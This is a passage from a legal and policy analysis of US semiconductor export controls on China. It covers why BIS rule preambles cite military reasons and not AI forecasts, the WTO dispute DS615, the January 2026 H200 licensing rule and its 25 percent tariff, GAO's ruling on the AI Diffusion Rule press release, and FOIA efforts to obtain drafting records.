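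A military reason is easier for an allied government to adopt. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies, is meant to prevent military buildups that threaten stability. Its members also agreed that it would not be directed against any state or group of states, and "We want to stay ahead of China in AI" sounds very much like a policy directed against a state. Washington could hardly have put its chip controls through Wassenaar anyway, because members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them. But Dutch and Japanese officials had spent decades explaining their own controls in Wassenaar's terms. European Union law also lets a member state add its own controls on dual-use goods for reasons of public security or human rights, but not to preserve an American lead in AI.

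Allies faced pressure for joining. In spring 2023, the South China Morning Post's *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US* reported that Beijing wanted the World Trade Organization (WTO) to examine the arrangement between the three countries. When asked about it, the Dutch trade minister said only that details still had to be worked out. A minister in that position would presumably find the controls easier to defend if the preamble to the US rule cited missiles.

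Yet Sullivan announced the search for the largest possible lead in a public speech while the US government was still trying to win over the Dutch and the Japanese. And if the military language was meant to persuade allies, an administration that cares less about persuading them should use less of it. The second Trump administration has been far more willing to pressure allies, but BIS still wrote about weapons and espionage in November 2026. The new drafters may have copied old wording that was first chosen for its effect on allies, but the text doesn't show whether they did.

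The AI Diffusion Rule fits this explanation somewhat better, since BIS seems to have adjusted its reasons to the many friendly countries affected. But that adjustment led BIS to discuss the future of AI in the preamble.

### China's case at the WTO

China began its own WTO challenge, DS615, in December 2022. Jaffe (2026) analyzes China's claims in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires members to treat each other's trade equally favorably, and it generally bars restrictions on exports other than taxes and duties. China says the chip controls break both rules.

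The complaint shows why a lawyer might want to keep technological leadership out of a preamble. In it, China quotes ECRA's statement of policy and argues that Washington uses export controls to maintain "its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing sectors" and to hold back other countries' development. The policy statement therefore weakens the US position at the WTO, even though it helps BIS at home. If a rule had mentioned keeping China from developing powerful AI, China would have had a better quotation than the one the statute gave it.

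The GATT's security exception makes military reasons more useful. Article XXI(b) lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations. These include "war or other emergency in international relations" and trade in goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".

In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' use of the emergency clause to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminum and its rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The Hong Kong panel required something close to a breakdown in relations between states. Jaffe concludes that the United States would do better to rely on the clause about military supply, although no panel has yet decided how it works. China replies that chips are mainly civilian goods, and *The Unsettled Governance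 of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* treats this dispute as typical of the trouble with dual-use items. Evidence that Chinese military bodies had bought Nvidia chips would help the American side, but a prediction that AI will automate research would add little because it isn't about supplying an army.

The incentive was real, but BIS doesn't seem to have followed it closely. In December 2024, when the case had been open for two years, BIS wrote in a rule that AI could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, a concern that covers individuals as well as military establishments. In the same rule, BIS complained that China's chip policy was hurting the American lead in technology, which is close to the motive China had accused BIS of having. BIS had also cited human rights in several rules, and human rights may count as a security interest without falling under the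 military clause.

The government may not have been very worried about losing a WTO case. In its reply to China, it made no military argument and said only that national security is a political matter that WTO panels can't review. The dispute has never reached a panel. If it did, the United States could block an unfavorable ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body has lacked enough members to hear a case since December 2019, after the United States refused to approve new ones. A government lawyer who knew this would have had little reason to edit a rule's preamble with a WTO case in mind.

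The vocabulary is also much older than the case. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licensing under the GATT. A US official had said the controls were for goods that would contribute "to the military potential" of other countries, almost the same words Congress later used in ECRA. Czechoslovakia objected that practically anything might add to a country's potential for war, and lost by 17 votes to 1. American officials were using this language decades before there were any AI forecasts to leave out, which supports habit as an explanation at least as much as trade law.

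### Secrecy and the wish not to provoke China

Secrecy is a good explanation for some omissions, but not for the missing forecast, which had nothing secret about it. BIS could hardly publish how US intelligence agencies know what a Chinese weapons laboratory does with its computers, but withholding that would only make the military argument less detailed. Buchanan says the strongest technical signal was a public 2020 paper on scaling laws, followed a few months later by GPT-3, which anyone could also read about. Sullivan complains that officials overvalue classified information, when unclassified sources are the better guide to developments in technology.

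Confidential information from companies may have mattered more later. Sullivan recalls that senior people from the AI laboratories came to the White House to explain what their systems could do and where they were heading. By 2024 an official's forecast might have depended on such a briefing, and BIS couldn't have published the details without the company's agreement. It could still have given a general forecast.

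Officials had a better reason to avoid saying that they wanted to slow China's AI. Sullivan says the White House considered the risk of retaliation before it issued the controls, including that China might cut off rare earths, the metals that American factories need for magnets and electronics. It wanted to avoid a spiral of countermeasures and to be able to say that it was "not in favor of a total technology blockade". Sullivan was talking mainly about how many products to restrict, but the same concern could easily affect wording, because a government can tolerate a restriction on military technology more easily than an announcement that a rival means to keep it behind.

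China could work out what the controls would do without the rule stating it. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal note on the October 2022 rule, describes the rule as an attempt to stop China from using, making or developing the most advanced chips. Sullivan had already said that the United States wanted the largest lead it could get. Perhaps officials saw a difference between a speech about America's lead and a regulation about China's decline. Diplomats do care about such differences, but this explanation is hard to test because almost any choice of words would fit it.

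Gina Raimondo, who was commerce secretary when BIS issued the first rules, played down the controls near the end of Biden's term. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she said, as quoted in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, and she called export controls "speed bumps". She may have meant it, or she may have been trying to calm Beijing.

### Departments that disagreed

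If Raimondo meant it, the head of the department that published the rules didn't share the White House group's hopes for them. The disagreement started early. According to WIRED, Chhabra and a colleague, Jason Matheny, told Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, that they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez remembers that the White House then pushed to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored approach.

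Officials who argue about the list of items may well disagree about the forecast behind it too, and they can avoid arguing about the forecast by leaving it out of the rule. Sullivan describes "trying to organize a government that has very different views on this". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. She thought people could support a measure because it would hurt China without settling what it was meant to achieve or how to tell whether it was working.

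This explanation fits the 2022 preamble well. A believer in the scaling laws and a Commerce official who saw AI as a handy tool could both accept that computers help with radar and logistics. The explanation also accounts for why the AI Diffusion Rule went further, even though ECRA had not changed since 2022. By then, departments had already approved more language about AI's future. In October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, which Sullivan introduced in a speech (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*). Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, recalls a line in its introduction about a "paradigm shift within AI". When BIS wrote three months later that better models "will" help malicious actors, it attributed the prediction to experts across the government.

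The November 2026 rule's argument about AI was as general as those in earlier rules. Compromise between departments is a less likely explanation here, because BIS credited only the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Other departments may still have had a say, or the new drafters may have had no forecast they wanted to publish.

An individual official may also be undecided about a forecast. In late 2025, Sullivan said that a government should act differently if AGI is close than if AI improves unevenly over a long period. But he didn't think that the government at the time or the big AI companies had worked out how confident they were in either scenario. Some of the people who approved the chip rules may also have had no definite forecast to publish.

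### What the public record can't separate

An official would have written more or less the same October 2022 preamble whether they sincerely thought military use was enough to justify the controls, copied the usual language of export control, or deleted a forecast to get a colleague's approval. The later interviews support the first explanation, but the people who gave them worked at the White House, and BIS staff wrote the rules.

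The explanations based on allies and trade law are just as hard to tell apart. Both give officials a reason to prefer military language when foreign governments are reading, and the talks with Japan and the Netherlands overlapped with the start of China's trade case. Neither explains the private letters, and Sullivan spoke openly about a lead despite both. The need to fit the statute explains the letters best, but it can't explain why Sullivan's speech also had no forecast about AGI.

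The drafting history might settle some of this. The Wire China reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so a memo presumably set out the case for them. If that memo relied on the scaling laws but Commerce's first draft of the rule left them out, the likely cause would be habit or doubt within the department. If the draft included them and a lawyer crossed them out with a note about section 4811, that would be strong evidence that the law caused the omission. A note from a diplomat about the Dutch would instead suggest that the reason was diplomatic.

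## Can the same legal standards justify loosening the controls?

BIS has used the Export Control Reform Act to loosen its chip controls as well as to tighten them. If BIS restricted chips because of the danger it described, it should have addressed that danger when it relaxed the restrictions. In its two major reversals, BIS dropped enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026. Both times it cited American leadership in AI and did not address its earlier warnings.

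### What the January 2026 rule allows

In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent payment to the US government. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for easier rules, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. BIS published its rule on January 15.

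Exporters still need a license for these chips, but reviewers no longer start from a presumption of denial if the chip is weak enough and the exporter meets certain conditions. The chip's total processing performance must be below 21,000, more than four times the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2023. There is also a limit on how fast the chip can exchange data with its memory. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

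- exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of what customers in the United States have received;
- the sale won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- the chips aren't for a military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no such user will get remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers, and has named any remote users from China, Russia and six other places;
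- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the 50 percent cap as a share of shipments in the preamble and as a share of total processing performance in the binding text. For a single chip model, the two measures are equivalent. If American customers had bought two million H200s since the chip's launch, Nvidia could send one million to China. American companies can also buy newer chips that China can't, so the cap doesn't limit China to half of America's computing power.

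Case-by-case review is available only for chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chip for its data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. That is odd as a security measure, since American officials could presumably inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in Hangzhou.

### What happened to the earlier warnings?

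BIS wrote that the change was needed to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, but did not explain how selling chips to China would help. Supporters of such sales usually argue that the revenue pays for American research and that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American technology. BIS could have made those arguments under ECRA's paragraph on leadership, which warns about harm to the competitiveness of American companies. But it cited only the sections that give it power over exports, not the statement of policy.

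Further on, BIS wrote that the conditions are meant to keep the buyer country's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Even a small US lead would satisfy that aim, so it is much weaker than the one Jake Sullivan announced in 2022, which was to keep the largest possible lead. BIS did not acknowledge that the aim had changed.

It also neither repeated nor withdrew its earlier claims about AI. In 2023 it had written that advanced models could improve the design of weapons, and in January 2025 that better models would help malicious actors. By 2026 officials might have decided that those predictions were wrong, that the H200 was no longer good enough to matter, or that the danger was real but worth accepting for other reasons. Each explanation would imply that they expected something different of AI, and the preamble doesn't show which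 is right.

In the binding text, BIS asks exporters to certify that their customers aren't military, which treats military use as something a seller can screen out. In December 2024, BIS had stressed China's policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces, which would make such screening much less useful. A cloud company that uses the chips must also agree not to share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named on the license, unless BIS gives permission. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model for anyone to download, as Chinese companies often do. So at least some of the drafters were still worried about the models, although the preamble doesn't mention what the models might be able to do.

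Most agencies would have to explain a reversal like this more fully. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must at least show that it knows it is making a change and give good reasons for the new policy. It must explain in more detail if the new policy rests on findings that contradict the old ones. That duty comes from the APA's provisions on court review, which don't apply to controls under ECRA. If they did, BIS would probably have had to explain how it now viewed its earlier warnings.

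BIS also classified the rule as one whose "primary direct benefit is to improve national security". This exempted it from a 2025 executive order that generally requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issue a new one. BIS could therefore use the national security label for a rule that let more chips go to China as well as for one that kept them out.

The text is also a poor guide to how BIS would use its discretion, because "case-by-case review" fits both the few shipments of the summer and the much larger sales of the autumn. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Three people with knowledge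 of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (The Information, *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping. It gave no reason, but AsiaOne reports that Beijing had restricted imports and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

### The payment that BIS left out

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (March 2026) examines the legality of the deal. It raises doubts only about the 25 percent payment, and none about BIS's power to relax its review policy or the security reasons BIS gave.

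The government collects the money as an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, but because of BIS's testing requirement they must enter the United States before going to China. President Trump imposed the tariff the day before BIS published its rule, using Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centers, startups, consumer products and many other domestic uses, so it is unclear whether anyone will pay the tariff on chips that stay in the country.

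Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. An essay in Lawfare called the payment plainly illegal, but the Congressional Research Service considers the question debatable. Opponents can argue that "in connection with" covers a charge under any statute if companies pay it to get a license. Supporters can reply that the tariff might also apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in the United States. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on fees.

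The tariff raises two other problems outside ECRA. First, it may not adjust imports, since these chips enter the country only because the government requires it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration may have adjusted imports in order to impose a tariff, when the law allows a tariff only in order to adjust imports. Second, the Constitution bans taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on the shipping documents and marine insurance of export cargoes because they burdened exporting, but it allows general taxes that happen to fall on exporters. It also allows fees for government services, although a charge based on the value of the chips doesn't look much like one.

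A court may never decide any of this. Chip companies have little reason to sue, because the government could refuse them licenses if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for access to the company's records and did not try to stop the arrangement.

BIS doesn't mention the payment in the rule and explains the testing requirement as a way to confirm what the chips can do. Yet according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, it is "widely accepted" that the purpose of bringing the chips to the United States was to collect the 25 percent. That would also explain the odd treatment of data centers in Malaysia, since chips sent there directly from Taiwan would never pass through American customs.

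BIS's lawyers had a good reason not to mention the payment. If BIS had written that it was easing the policy in return for money, opponents could have quoted the sentence as proof of a forbidden fee, although leaving it out couldn't make the payment legal. This is probably the clearest case among the chip rules where the law gave BIS a reason to omit something that mattered to the policy. But the President had already talked about the money in public, and it had nothing to do with the future of AI.

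### Dropping a rule by press release

BIS explained even less when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce it. BIS called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it was acting to keep the United States at the front of AI innovation and "maintain global AI dominance".

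Four months earlier, BIS had justified the rule partly by predicting what malicious actors could do with better models. Calling the rule counterproductive doesn't address that prediction. Officials could believe that AI will make terrorism easier and still think a worldwide license requirement would drive friendly countries to buy Chinese chips.

BIS said it would formally rescind the rule later, but it left the text in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use fast-track procedures to overturn it.

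On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that BIS had issued a rule when it told all exporters that it would not apply the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) starts from the APA's definition, which the Congressional Review Act borrows. Under that definition, a rule is an agency statement that carries out or sets policy and describes what the agency will do in the future. BIS's statement to exporters fits that definition.

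Commerce made two main arguments against this. One was that the press release was only the first step toward a formal rescission, not a final decision. GAO agreed that the planned rescission wasn't ready for review, but found that the order to stop enforcing was already complete, with no draft or comment period to follow. GAO also rejected the test of finality that Commerce had taken from court cases, because judges use that test to decide when a private party can sue, while the Congressional Review Act is about what Congress gets to see.

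Commerce's other argument was that agencies are free to decide how to enforce their rules. GAO had accepted this in earlier cases, for example when the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute everyone who entered the country illegally. That announcement changed how the department used its resources but left the law on illegal entry as it was. BIS, however, had set aside a whole set of license requirements for everybody. Commerce had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", and GAO quoted this as evidence that the decision affected more than the agency's internal business.

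GAO's decision didn't bring the AI Diffusion Rule back into force in practice, because GAO can't make an agency enforce a rule. But the law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the rule was still legally in effect and that BIS had not sent the press release to Congress. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so an exporter who relied on the press release in 2025 had to consider whether a later administration might bring one, at least until BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

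GAO's decision also shows that ECRA's exemption from the APA doesn't remove the duty to report rules to Congress, which comes from a different law. That duty wouldn't have made BIS explain much, though, because the report has to include only a copy of the rule, its effective date and a "concise general statement" about it.

### What does silence show?

The government can loosen a control even when its original reason for the control still holds. In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20, citing the risk that China would use it in supercomputers. In August, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to China for a share of the revenue, though the chip was just as useful in a supercomputer as before. Officials may still have believed in the danger but wanted the revenue, or better relations with China, more. The reason they gave in April, even if sincere, was therefore a poor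 guide to what they would do in August.

The same caution applies to using a preamble as evidence of what officials expected of AI. When BIS doesn't mention a forecast, the omission suggests that the forecast was unimportant only to the extent that an agency motivated by one would have mentioned it.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 200 chip rules. A forecast about AI was a main motive for 100 of them and played no real part in the other 100, so the prior odds are even. Suppose also that agencies without such a motive still publish a forecast 5 percent of the time, perhaps to make the rule sound more important.

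If agencies with the motive omit the forecast only 30 percent of the time, 30 rules from that group and 95 from the other will contain no forecast. A rule without a forecast then has a 30 in 125 chance, or 24 percent, of having been motivated by one. But if those agencies omit it 80 percent of the time, the chance is 80 in 175, or about 46 percent, so reading a whole preamble and finding no forecast should hardly change anyone's mind. These calculations use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

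| Starting probability that a forecast was a main motive | What BIS published | If motivated agencies are silent 30% of the time | If they are silent 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No forecast | 24% | 46% |
| 75% | No forecast | 49% | 72% |
| 50% | A forecast | 93% | 80% |

The second row is for a reader who is already fairly confident that a forecast mattered because of the interviews with Chris McGuire and Ben Buchanan. That reader should still think so after finding no forecast in the preamble, as long as agencies motivated by a forecast usually don't mention it. The last row shows that a published forecast is much better evidence than a missing one, because agencies that weren't motivated by a forecast seldom publish one.

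For the October 2022 rule, a figure nearer 80 percent seems more reasonable. BIS had no legal duty to give every reason, several departments may have had to agree on the text, and military reasons were familiar and sufficient. The H200 rule is further evidence that BIS will leave out something important that the public already knows about, although in that case the law gave BIS a special reason to do so. The figure should be lower for the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS was already discussing the future of AI at length there and could easily have added a stronger statement.

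Repeating the calculation for each new preamble would be a mistake because BIS drafters reuse approved wording, so a later silence may just be a copy of an earlier one. If the five restrictive rules were independent pieces of evidence, five silences would lower the probability from 50 percent to about 30 percent, even with the 80 percent figure. Allowing for this reuse, the true figure would be somewhere between 30 and 46 percent, and probably closer to 46.

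### Records that would tell more

Documents that an agency had less reason to edit for the public would be better evidence, as would several versions of the same document. One possible source is the explanation of each amendment that the administration must give to congressional committees. Legislators can also question officials directly, as they did when Kessler testified about the H200.

White House review files could be even more useful. Under Executive Order 12866, an agency is supposed to identify the substantive changes between the draft of a significant rule that it sent for review and the version it published. The President's budget office is supposed to release the documents it exchanged with the agency. These records would reveal a deleted forecast, unless it was classified or somebody had removed it before the draft reached the White House. BIS designated the H200 rule as significant,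 so there should be a file for it. The file for the October 2022 rule would be the most interesting, but it may not exist, because BIS claimed that the order didn't cover that rule.

Other records may contain evidence about the H200 deal. President Trump based the chip tariff on a Commerce Department investigation into semiconductor imports. The law requires the resulting report to be published but sets no deadline, and the report was apparently still not public in March 2026. The Delaware shareholders may also obtain records of what officials told Nvidia, and officials could have been franker with the company than with the public.

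A 2026 lawsuit shows how hard it is to get records from the government itself. That summer the White House finished a "voluntary" framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. On September 1 it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices for this information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

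The government's first response was 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still withheld the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On October 30 it listed 30 more records, totaling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. Its search covered BIS, the Treasury and the White House offices.

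Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the list of withheld records includes a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026. According to the government, the draft includes a discussion of legal authorities with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what it may lawfully do. This is close to the kind of document that could show whether the law affects how officials present their concerns about AI. But it concerns the review of models, so it might not mention chips.

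The government withheld the draft under an exemption for internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the President. The same exemption would probably cover a 2022 memo in which a lawyer crossed out a forecast. Agencies are also slow to answer requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports that the government's backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average. The protection for internal deliberations ends once a record is 25 years old, so records of the deliberations over the first chip rule will lose it in 2047.
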